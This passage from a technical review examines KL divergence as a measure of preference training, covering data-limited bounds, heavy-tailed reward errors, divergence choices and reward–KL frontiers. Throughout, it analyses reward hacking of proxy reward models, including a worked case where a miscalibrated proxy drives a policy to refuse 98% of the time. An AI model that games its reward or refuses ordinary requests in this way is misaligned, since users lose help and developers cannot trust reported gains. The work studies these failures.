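The part with KL is the square-root bound from the previous section, and the other part comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ · √(2 · log N).

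The researchers also construct a dataset and a proxy that come close to this upper bound. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of those responses. When KL and the dataset are both large, the result is within a factor of about √2 of the bound, even if the labels are noisy.

Because of the logarithm, the limit set by the data rises slowly as comparisons are added. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%, and doubling it would take about a trillion comparisons.

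The bound also suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), which is roughly 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons if p is 1. Each tenfold reduction in p lowers the budget by 2.3 nats. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for deciding how much to raise the budget as data accumulate than for setting it initially.

Gold reward never falls under this formula, because the theoretical proxy gives an average score to every response it has no information about. Extra KL brings no gain but does no harm. Real reward models often give unfamiliar responses high scores without good evidence, and training pushes the policy toward those responses, which lowers gold reward. With a proxy that scored unfamiliar responses closer to average, gold reward could in principle level off instead of peaking and then falling.

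To test how the results depend on data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They took 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy. The table shows how well four formulas fitted the results for the smallest proxy with noiseless labels. R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for.

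| Gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Across all ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, √(log M) had an R² of 0.947 to 0.992. These fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M. The plain logarithm fit slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels and almost as well elsewhere, although √(log M) predicted significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

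Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gain may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. They trained no policies and tested only best-of-n and reweighting sampled responses by exp(r/λ). Best-of-8,192 has a KL of about 8 nats, so the results are weak evidence about reinforcement learning runs that reach a much higher KL. They propose testing policy training and human preferences next.

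### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues proved that a small KL does not always limit the damage a flawed proxy can do, contrary to what the results above suggest. They write the proxy reward as the sum of a response's true value and an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, the policies from the previous section that earn unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL can have a true value no better than π0's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.

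The policy in the previous section's example raised its average reward by producing responses with extremely high rewards slightly more often. The response that scores a million points almost certainly owes its score to an enormous error in the reward rather than to its quality. If those high rewards are errors, the policy has gained nothing, because it behaves like π0 the rest of the time.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value under the optimal policy instead rises without limit as λ approaches zero, provided that the true value has no maximum. A KL penalty works as intended under these conditions.

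Catastrophic policies are one way to score well, but the theorem doesn't imply that training will find one. A real run is more likely to raise KL and reward together. Such policies also can't exist if the proxy has a maximum score.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to responses that have become much more probable. The version of order 2 is

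log(average of π(y|x)/π0(y|x) over responses from π).

KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, whereas the Rényi version takes the logarithm of the ratio's average. In the example above, the ratio for the rare responses is ten million, which barely affects KL but gives a Rényi divergence of about 4.6 nats. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that a limit on this kind of divergence also limits the reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions. In their experiments, such a limit kept proxy and gold reward closer together than a KL penalty did.

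There is little evidence that real reward models have heavy upper tails. The scores from Starling 7B-alpha showed no such tail on ordinary responses, and Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from a smaller, 1.4-billion-parameter reward model were roughly normally distributed even on random tokens. The gold model used by Aouad and colleagues had a longer tail on the low side for all four prompts they examined. These checks cover only a few models, and they measure the tails of the scores, not of the errors. Light-tailed scores still suggest light-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed errors could produce such scores only if equally extreme true values cancelled them out. Zhang and colleagues deliberately made rewards heavy-tailed and searched for token sequences that fool the reward model, so their experiments test a remedy but don't measure how common the problem is.

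Light tails alone do not prevent overoptimization. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the true value. In one of their examples, true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy makes errors only on responses with a true value between −1 and 1. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2, almost every response with a very high proxy score comes from this mediocre range, so stricter selection on the proxy favours large errors over real quality.

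*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to show that optimizing a proxy can make a policy much worse even when the proxy is bounded and looks accurate. Suppose that π0 gives a good response 99.9% of the time and a bad one 0.1% of the time. Good responses have a gold reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the proxy scores good responses 0 and bad ones 1. The proxy's mean squared error on responses from π0 is only 0.004. With λ = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each bad response by e¹⁰ before rescaling, so 96% of its responses are bad even though its KL from π0 is only 6.4 nats.

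A sample of 1,000 responses from π0 would contain about one of the bad ones, so validating a proxy on typical responses can easily miss the error that matters most. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore choose which responses to send to human experts by sampling from a policy optimized against the current proxy, with extra weight on that policy's rarer responses. They tested this on writing clinical notes and on a task designed to provoke flattery. Reward hacking persisted when they corrected the proxy with labels for typical responses, but decreased when they used their sampling method instead.

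## Whether equal KL means equal training strength

Two models that are each 10 nats from their initial policies have been trained equally only if a nat corresponds to the same amount of training for every training method, model size and initial policy π0. The evidence contradicts this for different methods, and there is little evidence about different sizes. A short calculation shows whether it holds for different initial policies.

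### Different training methods

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n to improve gold reward, and far more before gold reward began to fall.

Part of the reason is how each method searches. Best-of-n only chooses among responses sampled from π0, so its KL grows with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced. If the steps keep pointing in the same direction, KL grows with the square of the number of steps. A run at 1 nat after 100 steps would then reach 4 nats after 200 and 9 after 300. Best-of-n goes from 3.6 nats at n = 100 to 4.3 at n = 200 and 4.7 at n = 300.

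Gao and colleagues concluded that KL gives clean trends within any one method but should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods. One of their two reasons is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Suppose that π0 uses British spelling in half of its responses and American in the rest, and that the reward model ignores spelling. Best-of-n keeps the even split. A reinforcement learning run may drift to one spelling by chance, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, of KL without increasing the reward. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats. A policy with all ten changes that was otherwise identical to best-of-16 would have a KL of 8.8 nats instead of 1.84.

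If we sort responses into narrow bands of reward, the chain rule splits KL into the KL between the two policies' distributions over the bands and the average KL within a band. Best-of-n hardly changes the relative probabilities of responses with nearly equal rewards, so almost all of its KL is between bands. Reinforcement learning can add any amount of KL within bands. This would explain why Stiennon and colleagues found a larger KL for PPO than for best-of-n at the same average reward.

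Their other reason is that a very small but well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. In the two-response example, training made response B five times more common and produced a KL of 0.51 nats, less than settling on one spelling produces.

KL is still useful for monitoring a run. Lambert notes that researchers watch it closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

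### Different model sizes

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy reward model. They expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with a similar gap between proxy and gold reward. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. One explanation they suggest is that RLHF resembles Bayesian inference with π0 as the prior, and a larger policy only provides a more accurate prior.

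The experiment supports using KL to predict when overoptimization begins in policies of different sizes, but not to infer that equal KL brings equal benefit, because the gains differed.

Even the first conclusion rests on little evidence. Two sizes can't show a trend, and these two differ only by a factor of five. Both policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The curves are also so flat near the top that noise could hide a sizeable difference between the two peaks.

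A later experiment with three model sizes points the other way. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. In some runs they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for responses it considers improbable. In these runs, KL grew roughly linearly in the smallest and largest models without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model had overoptimized severely at similar values of KL. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that the amount of KL a model can tolerate depends on the model. However, they ran each setting only once and acknowledge that they can't rule out ordinary variation between runs as the cause of the middle model's result. The entropy bonus also doesn't pull the policy back toward π0, so these runs may be weak evidence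 about standard training.

A more basic difficulty would remain even with better experiments. Each model size has its own initial policy, so equal KL means equal distance from different starting points. Suppose a smaller model gives a good response to a prompt 10% of the time and a larger one 80% of the time, and training moves both by 0.20 nats toward the good response.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
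|---|---|---|
| Probability of a good response before training | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Probability after training | 0.33 | 0.995 |
| KL in nats | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gain in probability | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Factor by which the odds of a good response rose | 4.5 | 53 |

The gains are similar, but the larger model has almost nothing left to learn on this prompt, while the smaller one still fails two times out of three. The larger model also needed much stronger training. If a good response has reward 1 and a bad one 0, the penalized objective reaches these policies with λ = 0.67 for the smaller model and λ = 0.25 for the larger. The larger model could not use 0.51 nats on this prompt, because a perfect score would take only 0.22.

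Size also affects how fast KL grows, as with the small DPO models that moved much further than larger ones at the same settings.

### Different starting points

The choice of π0 matters even for a single model. It is usually the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning (Wu, Shi and colleagues, *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, 2026; *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, 2025). But a researcher could instead measure KL from the pretrained model, which can reverse which of two checkpoints has the higher KL.

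Suppose a pretrained model gives a detailed answer 10% of the time, and supervised fine-tuning raises this to 50%. One preference run then uses a reward model that favours brevity, and another uses one that favours detail.

| Model | Probability of a detailed answer | KL from supervised model | KL from pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the run favouring brevity | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| After the run favouring detail | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

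Measured from the supervised model, the brevity run moved four times as far as the detail run. Measured from the pretrained model, it moved only a fifth as far. The two values are related by

KL(π‖pretrained) = KL(π‖supervised) + average over π of log(supervised/pretrained).

The last term is large when preference training favours the same responses that supervised training did, and small when it undoes the supervised training. Because this term varies, a researcher can't convert one scale into the other by adding a fixed number. The supervised model is the natural reference for a claim about preference training alone, while the pretrained model suits a claim about how far a finished product is from raw pretraining.

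The problem worsens when the reference changes during a run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, warns that refreshing the reference changes what KL means. It describes runs in which reward rose and KL kept climbing while performance on a held-out test fell, typically between steps 100 and 300. It recommends keeping the original reference and either strengthening the penalty or stopping earlier.

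As with successive stages of training, the KL values from each part of a refreshed run don't determine the total. Suppose a run has two halves, each ending 4 nats from its own reference, a distance of 2 on the √KL scale. If both halves moved the policy in the same direction, it ends at a distance of 4 from π0, or 16 nats. If they moved it at right angles, it ends 8 nats from π0. Gao and colleagues assumed the first case when they analyzed repeated rounds of training, based on how KL grew in their runs.

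### Proxy reward and the penalty coefficient

The choice of starting point matters less for proxy reward than for KL. If a researcher measures gains from the pretrained model instead of the supervised one, every checkpoint's gain changes by the same amount, so the checkpoints rank in the same order. Changes in spelling and other features that the reward model doesn't score also don't affect proxy reward.

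Matching policies by proxy reward brings different methods closer together, but not completely. At the same proxy reward, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, and later reached a higher peak in gold reward. To compare policies of different sizes, they must all use the same reward model. Even then, two models with equal gains can differ like those in the table above, where only one has room to improve.

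For DPO, researchers can instead track the margin by which the policy favours preferred responses over rejected ones. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports both quantities for a version of DPO, averaged over eight runs. KL rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token as the margin grew from about 1 to 5, then stayed at 0.082 while the margin grew to about 7. The later growth may be continued training that is not reflected in KL, but the paper measured KL only on reference answers for one task, and the margin depended on the number format. For the same 20 pairs of responses, the final margin was 7.5 with weights stored in 4 bits and 3.0 in 16 bits. The KL values come from the 16-bit version, so some of the growth in the margin may not have occurred there.

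The penalty coefficient λ has one attractive property. At the exact optimum, a response that scores one point higher than another gains on it by a factor of exp(1/λ), whatever probabilities π0 gave them. The effects of successive stages therefore add up. If a second stage with the same reward model takes the first stage's optimum as its reference, the result is the optimum for a single stage with

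1/λ = 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂.

Two training stages at λ = 0.5 are equivalent to one at λ = 0.25. Using 1/λ to measure training strength would solve the problem of different starting points and remove the difficulty of comparing model sizes.

In practice, the penalty coefficient λ fails as a measure of training strength because runs rarely reach the optimum and because λ has no meaning for best-of-n. Runs that adjust λ to hold KL near a target, which Kwa and colleagues describe as common, also have no single value to report. Researchers also disagree about what λ does at a fixed KL. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL but takes more training steps. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit in gold reward, but they tested only one policy size and one proxy size. They also noticed that PPO's built-in limit on each update, which slows KL growth too, seemed to cause less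 overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

### Chi-squared divergence

Chi-squared divergence uses the same average ratio as the Rényi divergence described earlier, but without the logarithm:

χ²(π‖π0) = average of π(y|x)/π0(y|x) over responses from π, minus 1.

Some papers divide this by two. In the two-response example, the average ratio is 0.5 · 5 + 0.5 · 0.56 = 2.78, so χ² is 2.78 − 1 = 1.78.

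Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that χ² is the better quantity for predicting overoptimization, because it limits how inaccurate a reward model can become as the policy changes. A simplified version of their argument starts from the reward model's error on each response. Averaging the size of the error over π's responses is the same as averaging it over π0's responses with weights π/π0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

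average error under π ≤ √[(1 + χ²) · mean squared error under π0].

In an example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, a proxy with a mean squared error of only 0.004 leads to a policy that is bad 96% of the time. There 1 + χ² is 915, so the χ² bound on the average error is 1.91, which matches the actual average error. KL alone gives no such bound, because KL can be tiny when χ² is large. The earlier heavy-tailed policy, for instance, has a KL of 0.00015 nats and a χ² of about 100.

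Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a related guarantee for the true reward. If c is the correlation between proxy and true reward on π0's responses, and both gains are in standard deviations under π0, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · [proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²)].

With c = 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 1 at χ² = 4, but does not guarantee any true gain at χ² = 12. This suggests comparing methods at equal proxy reward, where the policy with the smaller χ² has the stronger guarantee.

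The experimental support so far concerns χ² as a penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained language models against a small reward model and treated a larger one's scores as the true reward. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with χ² and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the initial policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The difference of 0.13 between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Çağatan and Akgün report that they could not reproduce the results of Huang and colleagues. None of these experiments tests whether policies at equal χ² have equal gold reward.

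The main drawback of χ² is that it is hard to estimate. The average ratio depends heavily on rare responses whose probability has grown greatly, so a sample can easily miss most of it. It also grows exponentially with response length. In the earlier 200-token example, where training raises the probability of a good token from 0.5 to 0.7, KL is 16.5 nats but χ² is about 8 trillion. No feasible sample would estimate that reliably, and the bound on the reward model's error would be too loose to use.

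### Other divergences

KL and χ² are both f-divergences. Wu and colleagues define an f-divergence as the average of f(π/π0) over responses from π0, where f is convex and f(1) = 0. KL uses f(x) = x log x, and total variation uses f(x) = ½|x − 1|. Mroueh derived formulas for best-of-n under several f-divergences. These formulas are upper bounds in general and exact under the same conditions as the KL formula.

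| n | KL(π‖π0) | χ² | Total variation | KL(π0‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 0.78 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 0.99 | 992 |

Going from 16 samples to 1,000 roughly triples KL, multiplies χ² by almost 70 and raises total variation by about a quarter. All three divergences place the 1,000-sample policy further from π0, but by very different factors. Whether one model received "twice the dose" of another therefore depends on the choice of divergence.

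For very small changes to the policy, the choice of divergence hardly matters, because every f-divergence with a smooth f is then approximately a constant times χ². For KL, the constant is 1/2. The choice matters more at the distances that preference training usually covers.

Total variation is easy to interpret, since a value of 0.2 means that the probability of any behaviour on a prompt has changed by at most 20 percentage points. But it can't exceed 1, and for long responses it gets close to 1 early in training. In the 200-token example it is already above 0.99 at 16.5 nats, so a policy trained much further would have almost the same value.

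No f-divergence solves the problem of starting points. In the example with detailed and brief answers, the brevity run is further than the detail run from the supervised model but closer to the pretrained model, whichever f-divergence is used.

### Distance in Fisher geometry

Bai and colleagues suggested replacing √KL with the length of the shortest path (geodesic) between two policies in Fisher geometry, which measures small steps by how much they change the policy's probabilities. As *ENIGMA* (2025) explains, the KL between nearby policies is half the squared distance between them, so a small step has length √(2 · KL).

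If the path may pass through any distribution over responses, the distance is 2 · arccos of the sum of √(π(y|x) · π0(y|x)) over all responses. The two-response example gives 0.93, close to the 1.01 from √(2 · KL). Unlike KL, this distance is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality, so a refreshed run's total distance can't exceed the sum of the distances for its parts. But this distance can't exceed 3.14, and the 200-token policy is already at 3.11. Restricting the path to policies that the network can represent would avoid this ceiling, but finding the shortest such path is impractical for a network with billions of parameters.

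A researcher can more easily add up the lengths of the steps that training took. This path length keeps growing when a controller holds KL constant, and it doesn't reset when the reference changes. Suppose a policy stays 4 nats from π0 through 100 further updates, each with a KL of 0.005 from the policy before it. If a step's length is √(2·KL), each update adds 0.1, so the path grows by 10.

Some evidence suggests that step sizes are informative. Çağatan and Akgün measured the KL between consecutive policies and found that it stayed bounded with a KL penalty but kept growing with an entropy bonus, even in runs that looked healthy early on.

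Path length counts movement that later updates reverse, so a noisy run looks like a strongly trained one. It also depends on how often the researcher measures the policy. If the 100 updates point in random directions, measuring only every fourth policy gives a length of about 5 instead of 10. Best-of-n has no training path. One can construct a path of length log n by increasing n gradually from 1, which gives 2.8 for n = 16, but nothing shows that this is comparable with the path length of a reinforcement learning run.

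### Comparing models of different sizes by KL

A study might train models of several sizes and measure an outcome, such as accuracy, at several values of KL. To avoid the clearest problems, it should use one training method, one reward model and one set of prompts, and measure each model's KL from the checkpoint where its preference training began. If KL rose throughout a model's run, it then orders that model's checkpoints from least to most trained.

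The study has no way to convert KL at one model size into the equivalent KL at another. Its safe conclusions are therefore those that would still hold if the KL axis were stretched or compressed separately for each size. These include whether the outcome rises, falls or peaks, and how high a peak is. Rescaling the axis would change the slope of a curve, the KL at which it peaks and the difference between two sizes at 10 nats. The study can show that accuracy falls late in training for every size, but not that larger models lose accuracy faster per unit of training.

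Some differences between model sizes don't depend on which measure of training is used as the axis. If every measured checkpoint of the larger model is more accurate than every checkpoint of the smaller one, the larger model is more accurate over the range studied. Researchers should still report each model's accuracy before preference training, because the difference may have existed from the start. If the models' accuracy ranges overlap, researchers can plot the results against proxy reward as well as KL. A difference that appears on both plots is better supported than one that appears only against KL, which may come from the choice of axis.

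## The reward–KL frontier as a way to compare runs

The reward–KL frontier is the highest reward reached at each value of KL. Researchers usually draw one frontier for each training method, using the policies from its runs, and compare the curves. The method with the higher frontier reached more reward at the same KL from π0.

In a reward–KL plot, each policy is a point, with KL on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. One policy dominates another if it has at least as much reward and no more KL, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The frontier is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Many papers call it a Pareto frontier.

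A frontier can also cover every possible policy, regardless of training method. This best possible frontier rises most steeply at the start and gradually flattens. Any two policies can be combined into a third by flipping a coin before each response to choose which one generates it. This mixture's expected reward is the average of theirs, and its KL is at most the average of theirs. The best possible frontier therefore never dips below the straight line between two of its points. Its slope at any point equals the λ whose optimal policy lies there. Where the slope is 0.1, a small increase in KL raises the highest achievable reward at a rate of 0.1 points per nat.

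### Final policies and checkpoints

Researchers draw a method's frontier either by training several runs with different values of λ and plotting each final policy, or by plotting checkpoints from a single run. Sweeping over λ takes more compute because each point requires a full run.

The two curves can differ because a final policy has had more time to lose KL that doesn't increase reward. If a run drifts early on to a single spelling, as in the earlier example, a KL penalty can later restore the even mix, since this lowers KL without lowering reward. A checkpoint from the middle of a weakly penalized run may have the same total KL as that final policy, but with 0.69 nats of it still coming from spelling, so its reward will probably be lower.

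How much the frontier from a sweep differs from the frontier from a single run depends on which reward is on the vertical axis. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalized policies had higher proxy reward than unpenalized checkpoints at the same KL, but not higher gold reward. A sweep and a single run would therefore have given different proxy frontiers but the same gold frontier.

Chance also affects the two curves differently. Each point in a sweep comes from a separate run, so random variation between runs makes the curve jagged. Checkpoints from one run share its random seed, so an unusually good or bad seed can shift the whole curve while leaving it smooth.

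### Final reward and reward at equal KL

A run can end with a higher reward than another and still have the lower frontier. Suppose runs A and B use different methods to train the same initial policy against the same reward model, and B stops much earlier.

| KL in nats | Reward gain, run A | Reward gain, run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.80 (end) |
| 8 | 1.70 | not reached |
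| 16 | 2.40 (end) | not reached |

Run A finished with a higher reward than run B, 2.40 against 1.80, but B had 50% more reward at every KL that both runs passed through. B reached a gain of 1.80 points at 4 nats, and A reached the same gain at 9 nats.

The choice between the two final policies depends on how much a developer minds the extra KL. A's final policy has 0.60 more reward and 12 more nats, or 0.05 points per extra nat, so it is better under the penalized objective only if λ is below 0.05. The plot doesn't show how much reward B would have reached with more training. If its gain had kept growing with √KL at the same rate, B would have passed 2.40 at about 7 nats, but it might also have levelled off.

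### Efficiency and amount of training

The reward–KL frontier compares methods by efficiency, showing how much reward each obtains per unit of KL divergence from π0. This comparison doesn't require equal KL to mean equal training, so it can be used even though KL is a poor measure of how much training different methods have applied. Gao and colleagues took the same view when they described KL as a resource to be spent and called reinforcement learning far less KL-efficient than best-of-n.

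The policy in the earlier example matches best-of-16 in reward but has also drifted in ten ways that don't affect the reward, so its KL is 8.8 nats instead of 1.84. That figure is misleading as a measure of training strength but accurate as a measure of efficiency, because the policy moved almost five times as far for the same reward.

Whether such inefficiency matters depends on why a developer wants to stay near π0. Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat KL as a stand-in for how much of the initial model's general ability survives training. A drift in spelling leaves that ability intact, but it moves a policy as far right on the plot as a harmful change with the same KL. A frontier is therefore most informative when researchers also measure the abilities they hope to preserve.

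The methods must also share an initial policy, because each π0 has its own best possible frontier.

### Published comparisons

The 2023 paper that introduced DPO compared it with PPO on a sentiment task. A GPT-2 model wrote film reviews, and the true reward was a classifier's score for positive sentiment. DPO had the higher reward at every KL, even against a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same KL-penalized objective, so the gap reflected how well each one optimized it. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it used a small model and one early PPO setup. Amini and colleagues later used the same task to compare two ways of computing the gradient of the KL penalty. Models trained with their less noisy gradient were on the frontier more often.

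Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, plotted reward against KL during training. In standard RLHF, the reward model's score arrives only after the last token, so PPO has to work out which tokens contributed to it. Their method, attention-based credit, divides the score among the tokens in proportion to the attention weight each received in the reward model's last layer. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged, so any improvement in the frontier comes from easier learning.

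Attention-based credit achieved higher reward than ordinary PPO at almost every KL. The PPO curve was shaped like a hook because KL rose too far and then fell as the run converged, so PPO passed through some KL values twice, with different rewards. A frontier keeps only the higher reward at each KL, so a reader who looks only at the part of the hook where KL is still rising may underestimate PPO. Chan and colleagues also point out that stopping at a target KL could end such a run too early.

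In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), Brown, Wells and colleagues swept over λ and found that their method, KLQ, had nearly the same reward–KL frontier as PPO. KLQ learns to predict, for each possible next token, the reward still to come minus the KL penalty. It writes this prediction as λ · log(π/π0) plus an estimated value for the text so far, so improving the predictions also updates the policy. They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on summarization and dialogue, and measured the final policies on held-out prompts. In places, reward fell as KL rose, and the researchers took this as a sign of considerable noise in training.

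A language model judge nevertheless preferred KLQ's responses at every value of λ. This could mean that the methods differed in quality despite their equal frontiers, but the test used only 32 prompts per dataset. With 32 independent judgements, two equally good methods could easily produce a win rate anywhere between 33% and 67%. The test also used the same prompts for every λ, so agreement across the settings adds less evidence than it seems to.

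### A frontier with a different horizontal axis

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, report a much larger advantage for a method called dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR). DAR generates responses with the current policy πt, then fine-tunes on them with more weight on the better ones. Its penalty combines two divergences:

α · KL(π‖π0) + (1 − α) · KL(π‖πt)

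The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness, and used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model to score the responses. They swept λ for each method. On their plots, DAR lies above PPO, GRPO and RLOO (a simpler alternative to PPO) on all three tasks.

The horizontal axis for DAR shows the combined penalty, with α = 0.1. The paper doesn't specify the axis for the other methods, but their penalties include only the divergence from π0. KL(π‖πt) is usually small because πt is a recent policy, so the combined value can be little more than a tenth of KL(π‖π0). For example, a policy 20 nats from π0 and 0.05 nats from πt would appear at about 2 nats.

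The formula for DAR's best policy makes the problem clearer. In each round, this policy is proportional to

π0^α · πt^(1−α) · exp(r/λ).

If training converges, π and πt become the same policy, proportional to π0 · exp(r/(αλ)). This is also the optimal policy under a standard KL penalty with coefficient αλ. In theory, then, DAR converges to a point that a standard penalty could also reach, but the plot places it at one tenth of its actual KL from π0. If reward grows with √KL, this alone would make DAR's gain at a given position on the axis look about 3.2 times as large.

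The plots therefore don't establish that DAR has a better reward–KL frontier. The rewards on the vertical axis are unaffected, and DAR's were the highest on summarization and helpfulness and competitive on harmlessness. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, DAR's responses beat the initial policy's 92% of the time on average, compared with 85% for GRPO. These results are good evidence that DAR produces better policies, but they don't show that it moves less from π0 to do so.

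He and colleagues also added the combined penalty to PPO. One version used α = 0.9, for which the combined value would be only about 10% below the KL from π0. This version had a better frontier than standard PPO, and the choice of KL axis could explain little of the improvement. It also used a learning rate three times as high and made one pass over each batch of responses instead of four, so the new penalty may not be the only cause.

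### Computing the best possible frontier

Comparing two methods doesn't show whether either is close to the best possible frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimate that frontier from the responses of the initial policy, π0, without any training. Their Jeffreys identity gives the highest possible reward gain but depends on the optimal policy, so they rewrote the gain as a covariance under π0.

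For each prompt, they sample many responses from π0 and score them with the reward model. They then choose a λ and compute, over the sampled responses,

Z = average of exp(r/λ), and a weight w = exp(r/λ)/Z for each response.

The weight is the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies the response's probability. An average over the optimal policy's responses therefore equals a weighted average over π0's responses, which gives

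gain = average of w · r − average of r

KL = (average of w · r)/λ − log Z.

Because the weights average to 1, the gain is the covariance of w and r. The formula for KL follows from averaging the log ratio, r/λ − log Z, over the optimal policy. Each λ gives one point on the frontier. The researchers traced it out using 10,000 responses per prompt and values of λ from 0.01 to 10.

Suppose ten samples in the two-response example contain nine A's, with reward 0, and one B, with reward 1. For λ = 0.455, exp(r/λ) is 1 for A and 9 for B, so Z is 1.8 and the weights are 0.56 and 5. The average of w · r is 0.5 and the unweighted average reward is 0.1, so the gain is 0.4. KL is 0.51 nats. Both values are the same as before.

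Monteiro Paes and colleagues applied this to two tasks, using Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts and Zephyr-7B to give safe responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones. They trained 15 GRPO and 15 PPO runs for summarization, and 13 of each for safety. The table gives the largest gain within the KL range that the estimated limit covers.

| | Summarization, 1B | Safety, 7B |
|---|---|---|
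| KL range in nats | 0 to 7.96 | 0 to 9.14 |
| Estimated limit | 0.387 | 2.764 |
| Best-of-n, n up to 10,000 | 0.385 | 2.722 |
| Best GRPO run | 0.282 | 2.117 |
| Best PPO run | 0.214 | 2.084 |

Best-of-n stayed on or near the estimated limit at every KL. GRPO and PPO stayed well below it, and their best runs reached 55% to 77% of the largest possible gain.

The agreement at the far right of the plots partly results from the method. As λ approaches zero, the estimate puts all its weight on the best of the 10,000 samples, which is also what best-of-10,000 returns. The estimated KL can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, and near that value the estimated limit is probably too low. For normally distributed rewards, the true limit at 9.14 nats is a gain of 4.3 standard deviations, while the best of 10,000 samples averages only 3.9. The middle of the range is better evidence, because 1,000 samples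 gave almost the same curve there as 10,000. The result also fits the earlier calculation for normal rewards, where best-of-n reached 91% to 94% of the limit.

The results for GRPO and PPO depend heavily on the training settings. On the safety task, the gain from PPO ranged from 0.918 to 2.084. The main comparison uses runs with high gains and smooth learning curves, and excludes the two PPO summarization runs with the highest gains because they were too noisy. The table includes those two runs, which still fall far short of the limit.

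Monteiro Paes and colleagues see the gap as a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Some of it may arise because a trained model has to handle every prompt with one set of weights, whereas the limit is for a policy that can be ideal for each prompt separately. Best-of-n avoids this difficulty by scoring new responses to each prompt, but it requires generating up to 10,000 of them.

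The limit could also help researchers compare runs that start from different initial policies. They could report each run's gain as a share of the largest gain possible at its KL, which would account for some policies having more room to improve.

### Proxy frontiers and gold frontiers

A better frontier in proxy reward does not always mean a better one in gold reward. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty raised the frontier in proxy reward but not in gold reward, so it would have looked like an improvement on a plot of proxy reward alone.

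Greater efficiency can also lower the KL at which gold reward starts to fall, as it does for best-of-n.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe how a proxy can fit its training data perfectly and still mislead. If people compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals, the comparisons contain no information about how the two groups rank against each other. The proxy could then score every refusal 2 points too high without contradicting any comparison. If the two groups are equally good and π0 produces each half the time, the optimal policy for λ = 0.5 refuses 98% of the time. Its proxy reward rises by almost 1 point at a KL of only 0.6 nats, while its gold reward doesn't change. On a plot of proxy reward against KL, this would look like very efficient training.

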